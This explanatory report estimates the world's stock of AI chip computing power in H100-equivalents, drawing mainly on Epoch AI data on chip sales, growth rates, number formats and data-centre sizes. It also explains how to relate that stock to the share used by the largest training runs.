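# The World's Stock of AI Computing Power and the Share Used by the Largest Training Runs

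## What is counted and in what units

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the parallel arithmetic that modern AI uses. The main examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them by the tens of thousands in data centres to train new AI models and run finished ones for customers. The world's stock of AI computing power is the combined speed of all these chips. It grows so fast that figures are usually out of date within a few months.

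A related quantity is the share of the stock used by the largest training run. If that share is small, a developer can train a much bigger model by buying or renting more existing chips, but if it is large, the developer has to wait for factories to make more. Many public figures on both quantities come from Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes open databases of chip sales, data centres and AI models.

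### What an AI chip consists of

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor does the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of these processors, many at a time, on thin discs of silicon called wafers, which are typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor that hold the model's numbers and feed them to the processor. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it, and it is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory on one base; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Google's TPU7x, for example, combines two processor pieces with 192 gibibytes of HBM. Processors,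 memory and packaging each have their own production lines and shortages, and a processor is useless without its memory. Epoch AI estimates that four chip designers spent roughly $53 billion on components in 2025, excluding servers, networking, cooling and buildings.

### Operations and operations per second

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations it performs. The speed of a chip, a data centre or the whole stock is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. The two units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Manufacturers' spellings can obscure this difference, since Nvidia's specification sheets use "teraFLOPS" and Google's use "TFLOPs" to mean trillions of operations per second.

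The speed on a chip's specification sheet is a peak, which the chip reaches only if its arithmetic circuits always have data ready to process. In a real training run, the circuits spend much of their time idle, waiting for memory or for results from other chips, and occasionally a machine fails and the run has to restart from a saved copy. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that remains after these losses. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43% for training its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 on a cluster of H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024.

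### Number formats

The same chip has several peak speeds, one for each number format. A format for fractional numbers uses one bit for the sign, a few for the exponent (which sets the scale) and the rest for the mantissa (which sets the precision). With fewer bits, the numbers are coarser. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has 128 steps between 1 and 2, while an 8-bit format with three mantissa bits has eight. But shorter numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and less memory traffic, so the same chip can perform more operations per second. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed.

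The rated speed of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs, doubles each time the number of bits is halved, from 360 quadrillion operations per second in 16-bit to 720 in 8-bit and 1,440 in 4-bit. These figures assume sparsity, a technique in which half the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zeros that the chip skips. Large training runs rarely use it. According to a footnote in Nvidia's H100 datasheet (2024), speeds are half as high without sparsity, so the H100's listed 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second becomes 1,979 trillion in ordinary, "dense" arithmetic. The same sheet also lists 1,979 trillion as the 16-bit speed with sparsity. Copying a number from the wrong row or overlooking the footnote therefore gives a result that is off by a factor of two, an easy mistake to make when adding up chips from several makers.

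Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues proposed two 8-bit number formats in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) and used them to train language models with up to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results effectively matched those of 16-bit training, and 8-bit arithmetic has since become common for both training and running models.

Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the 4-bit format NVFP4 adds a shared 8-bit scale factor for each small block of numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a technical report from Nvidia, describes training a multi-billion-parameter model in this format on trillions of tokens (word fragments), with accuracy comparable to that of 8-bit training. This is good evidence that 4-bit training can work, but weaker evidence that the largest runs use it. As late as October 2026, *What Matters for NVFP4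 Training?* (2026), a comparison of 4-bit recipes on medium-sized models, left open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

### The H100-equivalent

Because chips differ so much in speed, a count of chips is not very informative. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses every chip as a multiple of the H100:

H100e per chip = the chip's dense 8-bit peak ÷ 1,979 trillion operations per second

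Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a speed of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the chip, which is 2.33 times the H100's 1,979 trillion. A million TPU7x chips therefore add 2.33 million H100e to the stock. The ratio is the same at 16 bits, where the TPU7x's speed is 2,307 trillion operations per second and the H100's dense speed is about 990 trillion.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | H100e |
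|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1,299 | 0.66 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU7x | 4,614 | 2.33 |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 5,000 | 2.53 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the main public count of the stock, uses this unit because 8-bit formats are now in wide use and the choice of format usually barely changes the ratio between two chips. The TPU v6e is one exception. Google Cloud lists it at 918 trillion operations per second in both 16-bit and 8-bit floating point. By that figure, it would count as 0.46 of an H100. Epoch AI's sales data counts it as 0.93 because the chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit whole numbers and the unit accepts either kind of 8-bit arithmetic.

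Older studies often count in 16-bit operations, so converting their totals to H100e requires dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit, which is 20 million H100e. Dividing by the H100's 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s would wrongly give 10 million.

The H100e has two weaknesses that matter for growth rates. If 4-bit training becomes normal, the unit will understate the performance of new chips. A GB300 performs 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which is 7.6 times the H100's best speed, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode. The unit also ignores memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a chip can serve users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the stock's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long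 tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that includes memory and communication, while the stock's 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold. The H100e is still the best single unit available for the arithmetic of training runs, but it is a poor guide to how many users the stock can serve.

### Chips sold, chips running and chips added

A stock figure may count chips sold or chips in operation, and the two differ widely because the stock is growing so fast. Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they have been switched on. Estimating the operational stock from this count requires the lag between sale and use, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes to be between about six weeks and six months. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that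 year it said "weeks". The full lag may be longer, because chip makers may book a sale well before the chips reach the data centre.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that cumulative sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. With a lag of one quarter, the operational stock was about 16 million; with two quarters, about 12 million. Both a two-quarter lag and no lag are reasonable assumptions, but the same training run's share of the stock is two thirds larger under the first.

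Retirements matter much less. Epoch AI does not explicitly account for scrapped chips, but in a stock that triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only 1/27 of the total, or under 4%.

Additions are the capacity of the chips sold in a given period, usually a quarter. They reflect current factory output better than the total does. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its quarters do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts them by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, which makes the quarterly figures smoother than actual sales.

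### What the chips do

In training, chips process a vast amount of data and adjust a model's parameters a little at each step. The largest training run to date is the one that has used the most FLOP. Experiments are the rest of a developer's research computing, such as small trial runs to choose a design and failed attempts. Inference is running a finished model, for example to produce a chatbot's answer.

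Research and inference compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the leading developers cover both, so they set only an upper limit on the chips available for one training run. A good part of the stock is used for other work. Google and Meta, for example, use many of their chips to decide which advertisements and posts people see.

### From the stock to a training run

The size of a run and the size of the stock are related by an identity:

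run FLOP = stock FLOP/s × chip share × utilization × seconds of training

The chip share is the fraction of the stock's FLOP/s that a training run occupies while it lasts. Suppose the operational stock is 10 million H100e, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, and a developer trains a model on 100,000 H100e for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 25% utilization. The chip share is 1%, and the run uses 2 × 10²² × 0.01 × 0.25 × 8.64 million ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

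The year share is the run's computation as a fraction of what the whole stock could perform in a year. At the same 25% utilization, 10 million H100e perform about 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year, so the year share is 0.27%. It is lower than the chip share because the run used its chips for only 100 days out of 365. If the developer had used twice as many chips for half as long, the chip share would have been 2%, but the year share would still have been 0.27%.

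The chip share and the year share are both valid, but they measure different things. A chip share of 1% means that a run of the same length could be 100 times bigger if it used every chip in the world. The year share shows how the world's computing is divided between one model and everything else. It is also easier to estimate for a secretive developer, because it requires the run's total FLOP but not the number of chips or days.

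The utilization has to be measured against the same peak speed as the stock. Meta's 38 to 43% was a fraction of the H100's 16-bit peak, which is equivalent to only about 20% of the 8-bit peak that defines the H100e. Using 40% in the identity with a stock measured in H100e would make Meta's run look half as demanding as it was. The year share also has to use the average stock over the year. A stock that triples steadily over twelve months averages only 61% of its final size, so using the December figure would make the year share too low.

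### Growth rates and doubling times

Some sources give growth as a yearly multiple and others as a doubling time. The conversion is:

months to double = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln (yearly growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2.5× a year gives 8.32 ÷ 0.916, or 9.1 months. Growth of 3.3× gives 8.32 ÷ 1.194, or 7.0 months.

Epoch AI's two yearly growth rates measure different things. The 2.5×, from October 2026, is the growth since 2024 in quarterly additions. The 3.3×, from data of January 2026, is the growth since 2022 in total capacity, as Epoch AI counts it. The 3.3× is higher partly because it covers 2023, when Epoch AI notes that additions grew roughly sixfold as the H100 arrived and the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips. It is also higher because a new stock grows faster than its additions for a while. If additions in four successive years are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units,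 starting from nothing, the stock goes from 1 to 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4. Its yearly growth is then 3.5×, 2.8× and 2.6×, and it keeps falling towards 2.5×. A forecast that assumes 3.3× growth is therefore likely to overshoot unless additions speed up again, and the error compounds. Over three years, the stock would grow 36-fold at 3.3× a year, compared with 16-fold at 2.5×.

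## The world's stock of AI chips, counted from sales

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they have sold, but they report their revenue every quarter, and dividing that revenue by an average price gives an estimate of the number sold. Most of the AI Chip Sales dataset is based on this calculation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon.

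### Nvidia

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of the data-centre division, which has brought in more than 80% of the company's sales since 2024. It subtracts revenue from networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, leaving "compute" revenue of $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. It then deducts another 1 to 5% for software and cloud services.

The next step is to divide each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia does not publish a full breakdown, but its executives often mention product shares when they present results. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, they reported $11 billion from Blackwell, the successor to the H100's generation, Hopper. In the next quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue.

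Prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia. They vary because large customers get discounts and a GPU costs more as part of a complete server, so the institute uses ranges: $22,000 to $30,000 for a Hopper GPU in 2025, $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the newer GB300.

For example, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue corresponds to about 297,000 GPUs at $37,000 each, a price near the middle of the GB200's price range. Two of the fiscal quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 198,000 of those GPUs belong to the last calendar quarter of that year. The dataset's January 2026 table lists 201,000, with a 90% interval (a range that should contain the true number nine times out of ten) of 172,000 to 235,000. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, these GPUs added about half a million H100e to the stock.

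Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that can be used to check the revenue model. He said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Each Blackwell package holds two pieces of processor silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the second figure means 3 million GPUs in the usual sense. The revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, which is slightly too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is 15% too low. These errors partly cancel when the chips are converted to computing power. The model's total is 10.7 million H100e, about 7% below the 11.6 million that Huang's figures imply.

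### The other designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and orders production from TSMC. Google's purchases therefore appear in Broadcom's revenue. Neither company publishes a price, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and estimates that a TPU7x costs Broadcom $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross margin, Google pays roughly $12,000 per chip. Two outside estimates are close to this, but a third is only $8,000. At that price, the same revenue would mean 50% more chips.

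For example, Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors was $16.7 billion in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. In 2025, custom processors brought in about 65% of Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue, and Google bought about 90% of them. If those shares stayed the same and each chip sold for $12,000, Google would have bought about 810,000 chips in the quarter. Epoch AI published a figure of roughly 800,000, though its inputs for 2026 may have been different.

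In February 2026, Amazon said that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which could mean delivered or already running. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million, based on two large data centres and a guess at their share of Amazon's chips. That was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, which shows that counts based on indirect evidence can be far off. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure. As of February 2026, its count left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of data.

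AMD reports revenue from its AI GPUs together with revenue from ordinary server processors. It has said that the GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters the split is an estimate. For the third quarter of 2025, the assumed GPU share of the combined $4.34 billion is 40 to 53%. Prices are also uncertain, with a range of $10,000 to $20,000 for the MI325X GPU.

The institute has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on analysts' chip counts. Its best estimate for 2025 is 600,000 Ascend 910Cs and 200,000 of the older 910Bs, together equal to 530,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips, possibly because it covered only those made entirely in China. Cambricon's sales are easier to count because its annual report lists 117,436 chips sold in 2025. Subtracting about 7,200 small chips for use outside data centres leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s, or 29,000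 H100e at 0.26 H100e each.

### The size of the stock

The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 amount to about 4 × 10²² FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, or 2 × 10²² in 16-bit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a lower figure, more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to 8 January 2026, when sales data for the last months of 2025 were still incomplete.

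Sales up to the end of September 2025 came to about 16 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists the dataset's latest update as 24 November 2026, and in the same month Epoch AI reported that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total would have reached about 42 million H100e, or 8 × 10²² FLOP/s, by the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation and could easily be off by several million H100e.

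The split by designer in the table below adds up the quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026, with the Trainium2 figures lowered to match Amazon's disclosure. It runs through September 2025, the end of the last quarter with complete data for every company listed.

| Designer | H100e sold from 2022 to September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 67% |
| Google | 2.8 million | 18% |
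| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 0.9 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.6 million | 4% |

Cambricon's share was under 0.2%. Google's chips rose from about 14% of additions in 2024 to 21% in the third quarter of 2025.

According to Epoch AI, a typical 90% interval for a company runs from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The interval for Nvidia's main chips is narrower, usually within 15 to 20% either way. The interval for the first TPU7x shipments in the third quarter of 2025 is much wider, from 24,000 to 78,000 chips. The total is more reliable than most of its parts, because Nvidia accounts for two thirds of it and errors for different companies partly cancel. The original mistake about Amazon was large, but it inflated the total by only about 0.7 million H100e. The end-2025 total is unlikely to be off by more than about 20%.

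### Comparing the growth rates

Published growth rates for AI computing power range from 2.3× to about 6× a year. They are compatible because they cover different chips and periods, and because some describe growth in the total stock while others describe growth in additions to it.

| Published | What grew | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock of Nvidia chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3× (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5) |
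| January 2026 | Additions, all designers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3× (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) |
| October 2026 | Additions, all designers | 2023 | about 6× |
| October 2026 | Additions, all designers | since 2024 | about 2.5× |

The 3.3× is the yearly growth rate of additions, because Epoch AI fitted the trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, although it presents the figure as growth in total computing capacity. It is therefore directly comparable with the October figures. One year of 6× growth followed by two years of 2.5× multiplies additions by 37.5, which averages 3.3× a year. So the lower figure from October does not mean that growth suddenly slowed in 2026.

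Additions to the stock rose from about 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023.

The 2.3× figure comes from an older study in which Epoch AI counted only Nvidia chips, allowed three months for installation and deducted chips that had probably failed. That study covers several years before the boom and starts from an existing stock, while the newer dataset starts from zero in January 2022. The older study put Nvidia's stock at the end of 2022 at 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 0.86 million H100e. The newer figure is only 0.27 million, partly because the dataset contains far fewer A100s, and this lower starting point makes later growth look faster.

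By the end of 2024 the two counts were much closer, at 3.9 million H100e in the older study and 4.7 million in the newer one, which does not subtract chips that had failed or were not yet installed. Their disagreement about 2022 is unresolved, but the gap is about 0.6 million H100e, a trivial part of today's stock.

Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant, and any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

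Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, Epoch AI reported on 4 November. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the average chip was about 20% faster. Broadcom began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, in its third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That fits the average of 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly more than the TPU7x's 2.33.

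TPU shipments grew between 2.5 and 3.2× in about a year, to 2 million H100e, whereas doubling every quarter would have meant 16-fold growth. In the January 2026 data, TPU shipments were 0.63 million H100e in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.80 million in the third. The growth estimate is a range because Broadcom's third quarter, which ends around the start of August, overlaps both. Much of the recent jump made up for slower growth in the preceding quarters. The 2 million H100e were probably a little over a fifth of all additions, about the same share as a year earlier.

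### Why growth of the stock approaches growth of additions

The stock tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100e, a gain of 13.3 million. If additions keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. In the table, additions grow 2.5-fold each year from the 2025 figure, and no chips are retired.

| Year | Additions (million H100e) | Stock at end of year (million H100e) | Growth of the stock |
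|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 3.00× |
| 2026 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 2.67× |
| 2027 | 83.3 | 136.7 | 2.56× |
| 2028 | 208.3 | 345.0 | 2.52× |

Each year, the stock grows by a factor of 1 plus the ratio of that year's additions to the stock at the start of the year. For 2026, this factor is 1 + 33.3 ÷ 20, or 2.67. The stock at the start of 2027 is therefore 2.67 times as large as a year earlier, but additions in 2027 are only 2.5 times as large as in 2026, so the ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.56. It keeps falling toward 1.5, where the stock and additions both grow 2.5-fold a year.

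The calculation fits the growth so far in 2026. If additions rise steadily each quarter and total 33.3 million for the year, the stock at the end of September is about 42 million H100e, the same as the estimate from the reported 2.6× growth. The table's figures for later years are only arithmetic.

### More chips, faster chips and more spending

Additions grow when factories make more chips or when each chip is faster. From the buyers' side, they grow when companies spend more or when a dollar buys more speed. The same total can be written both ways:

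additions = number of chips × H100e per chip = spending on chips × H100e per dollar

The table applies this to the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, using quarterly estimates from Epoch AI. It leaves out Amazon, whose chip numbers in that release were too high.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions (H100e) | 1.23 million | 3.50 million | 2.9× |
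| Chips | 1.88 million | 2.13 million | 1.1× |
| H100e per chip | 0.65 | 1.65 | 2.5× |
| Spending on chips | $28.4 billion | $48.9 billion | 1.7× |
| H100e per million dollars | 43 | 72 | 1.7× |

The number of chips hardly grew. Nvidia sold slightly fewer GPUs than a year earlier, but their total computing power was 2.9 times as high, partly because its chips became bigger. A Blackwell GPU has two large pieces of processor silicon, while a Hopper has one. The number of these pieces Nvidia sold rose about 1.8-fold, and speed per piece rose about 1.6-fold. The number of GPUs is therefore a poor measure of how much work chip factories had to do.

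Performance per dollar improved by about 66% in that one year, compared with the historical rate of about 30% per year reported by Epoch AI. Much of the difference comes from the switch from Hopper to Blackwell, as the price per H100e of each chip shows.

| Chip | Estimated price | H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
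| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI355X | $27,500 | 2.54 | $10,800 |
| Google TPU7x | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |

The low prices of Google's and Amazon's chips are what the two companies pay their suppliers and exclude their own design costs, while Nvidia's prices include its gross margin of about 75%. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU in the GB200, costs only about $6,400 to make. A company that designs its own chips can therefore get much more computing power for its money without any advance in technology, if it buys enough chips for the savings to cover the design cost.

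Export rules have raised the price of computing power for Chinese buyers. Nvidia made the H20 for China with its arithmetic speed cut to 15% of an H100's (0.15 H100e), and sold it for about $12,000. Chinese buyers were therefore paying about $80,000 per H100e, more than three times the price of an H100, until the US government blocked H20 sales in April 2025.

Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest operators of cloud data centres, has been growing at about 70% a year, and performance per dollar has been improving by 30% a year. Together, these long-run trends give growth of 1.7 × 1.3, or 2.2× a year, slightly less than 2.5×. The rest of the growth must come from faster improvements in price, a shift towards cheaper custom chips, spending by other buyers or a rising share of budgets going to chips. If these other sources run out while hyperscaler spending keeps growing at 70%, additions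 to the stock will grow at about 2.2× a year. By the same arithmetic as before, growth of the stock would then drift towards 2.2× as well.

### What the sales count leaves out

Epoch AI believes that AI chips from companies the dataset does not cover make up less than 10% of the world's stock, based on company research and the supply of components such as HBM. Meta, for example, said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, but most are probably early models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in the middle of the year and probably missed the target. Meeting it would have added only about 1% to the stock.

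The count includes chips that have since failed. There is little evidence on how long GPUs last, and the two results Epoch AI used in its older Nvidia study differ widely. In a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, observed over six years, the average time between failures was 2.9 years per GPU. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per GPU every nine years. Many of these failures were probably repairable, so the chips may last longer. The Nvidia study assumed an average life of five years. Assuming three years instead lowered the end-2024 total from about 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, while assuming nine years left it about the same. The growth rate stayed at 2.3× in both cases.

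The dataset also excludes gaming GPUs, which researchers sometimes use for small AI projects. These are a much smaller business for Nvidia, which has earned close to 90% of its revenue from data centres in recent years. Revenue may understate their share of computing power, because gaming cards offer a lot of arithmetic for their price. But they lack the memory and fast connections that large training runs need, and their owners mostly use them for other things.

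Smuggling should have little effect on the world total. Nvidia records a sale when a chip leaves for its first buyer, so a chip later smuggled into China has already been counted. But smuggling can distort the split between countries. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. Undeclared shipments to China would make the Chinese share too low.

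### Memory speed and the Inference Performance Index

The most important omission is the quality of the chips, particularly the speed of their memory. To produce each new token of an answer, a chip has to read a large part of the model's parameters from memory. The arithmetic circuits often finish before more data arrives, so memory speed limits how quickly the chip can produce an answer. Agents make this worse, because the chip also has to store and reread a growing record of the task.

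Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e, the same as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The B300 likewise counts the same as the B200, although it has about 100 gigabytes more. When Nvidia's customers moved from the B200 to the B300 in 2025, the stock became better at serving users, but H100e does not measure that improvement.

Epoch AI has separately estimated the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, which is the amount of data they can move to and from memory each second. For each model, it multiplied the number of chips shipped by the chip's bandwidth. Nvidia does not report the H100 and H200 separately, so Epoch AI estimated how quickly the H200 replaced the H100 by fitting a curve to six public data points.

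The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, also accounts for communication between chips. By this measure, the stock's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for its 8-bit speed. Each unit of 8-bit speed therefore provided about 77% more capacity for running agents than a year earlier.

The gain does not carry over to training in the same proportion. Training processes many tokens at once, so chips do much more arithmetic each time they read the parameters, and peak speed is usually the tighter limit. For this reason, conversions to H100e are most accurate for training, as Epoch AI notes, and the 2.6× figure is the better measure of how much the stock's capacity for larger training runs has grown.

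## The stock counted from data centres and power

Sales figures give the size of the stock, but not where the chips are, whether they are running or how many are at each site. Location matters for training because the chips in a large run constantly exchange results, and the fastest links are short. A second count, Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, is therefore made site by site. It treats buildings as one data centre if they are less than about 10 km apart and share an operator or a chip owner.

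### From cooling fans to chips

A modern AI data centre is hard to hide because it produces so much heat that rows of cooling fans cover the roof or the ground outside, where satellites can photograph them. Backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish it from a warehouse. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then looks for permits. Diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the application may list their number and capacity or even include blueprints.

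The next step is to convert the cooling equipment into IT power, the most that the site's computing equipment can draw:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to model how a cooling unit's capacity depends on its type, size and fans. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers of two fans each, the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, compared with about 212 MW calculated from the water flow in a permit.

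The number of chips follows from the IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × 1.74)

A GB200 GPU is rated at about 1.2 kW. Multiplying by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and the network gives about 2.1 kW of IT power per GPU. Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, has eight buildings of 103 MW, each enough for about 50,000 of these GPUs. At 2.53 H100e per GPU, each building holds about 127,000 H100e and the whole site just over a million.

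Owners often keep secret which chips a data centre contains. When they do, Epoch AI assumes it contains the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier. Some of Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership come from its own data-centre research, so to avoid circular reasoning it uses only figures that don't depend on that research.

Where other evidence was available, the cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118% of the reference value. This range overstates the model's accuracy because Epoch AI had tuned it on the same data. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers led one analysis of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings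 have no obvious fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Company statements are more reliable when they exist. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites SpaceX's IPO filing, which listed about 110,000 GB200s for the first cluster at this site in Memphis, Tennessee. Inside information can also change an estimate. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch lowered its estimate of the planned size of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, because an industry expert said that six of the buildings did not hold the AI chips it had assumed.

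### What a partial count can show

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 sites, which held about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100e counted from sales at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). On 31 March 2026, the listed sites had 5.2 million H100e in operation. Epoch AI compared this with the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, allowing three months for installation, and estimated that the database covered 26% of them.

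Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, reported that the data covered 27% of the world's stock in July and gave a total of about 12 million H100e at more than 60 sites. The 12 million must include chips for unfinished buildings, because if it were 27% of the stock, the stock would be 44 million H100e, more than companies had sold by then. The share covered reached an estimated 44% by 16 September, with 86 sites, and 46% (90% interval 30 to 79%) by 3 December.

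Most of the rise in the database's total since July probably came from adding sites to the list rather than from construction, so the total is a poor guide to how fast the stock is growing. It does set a lower limit on the operational stock, and the database also shows when particular buildings opened. The database is most useful for the largest sites, because Epoch AI looked for those first and believes it has missed few of them.

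### The largest single site

| Date | Site | Chip owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
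| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

Epoch AI calculated from the records up to May 2026 that the record size grew 3.3× a year, doubling every seven months. The trend rests on only ten uncertain data points. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1× a year. Extending the central trend to late November gives about 1.4 million H100e, very close to the latest estimate for Colossus 2, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI).

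The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months. It rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which explains much of the difference. The growth in power also looks slower because the first record holder, Google's Papillion site in Nebraska, used inefficient chips. It had only 80,000 H100e for its 237 MW, while Colossus 1 had 100,000 for 139 MW a month later.

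### Which sites opened on time

In June 2026, Epoch AI published expected dates for the next expansions. The table compares these dates with Epoch AI's ranking of the largest sites in late November.

| Site | Forecast in June 2026 (H100e) | Estimate in late November (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by 1 July | 1.475 million |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.019 million |
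| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 by 14 June | 769,000 |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 by 15 November | below 769,000 |

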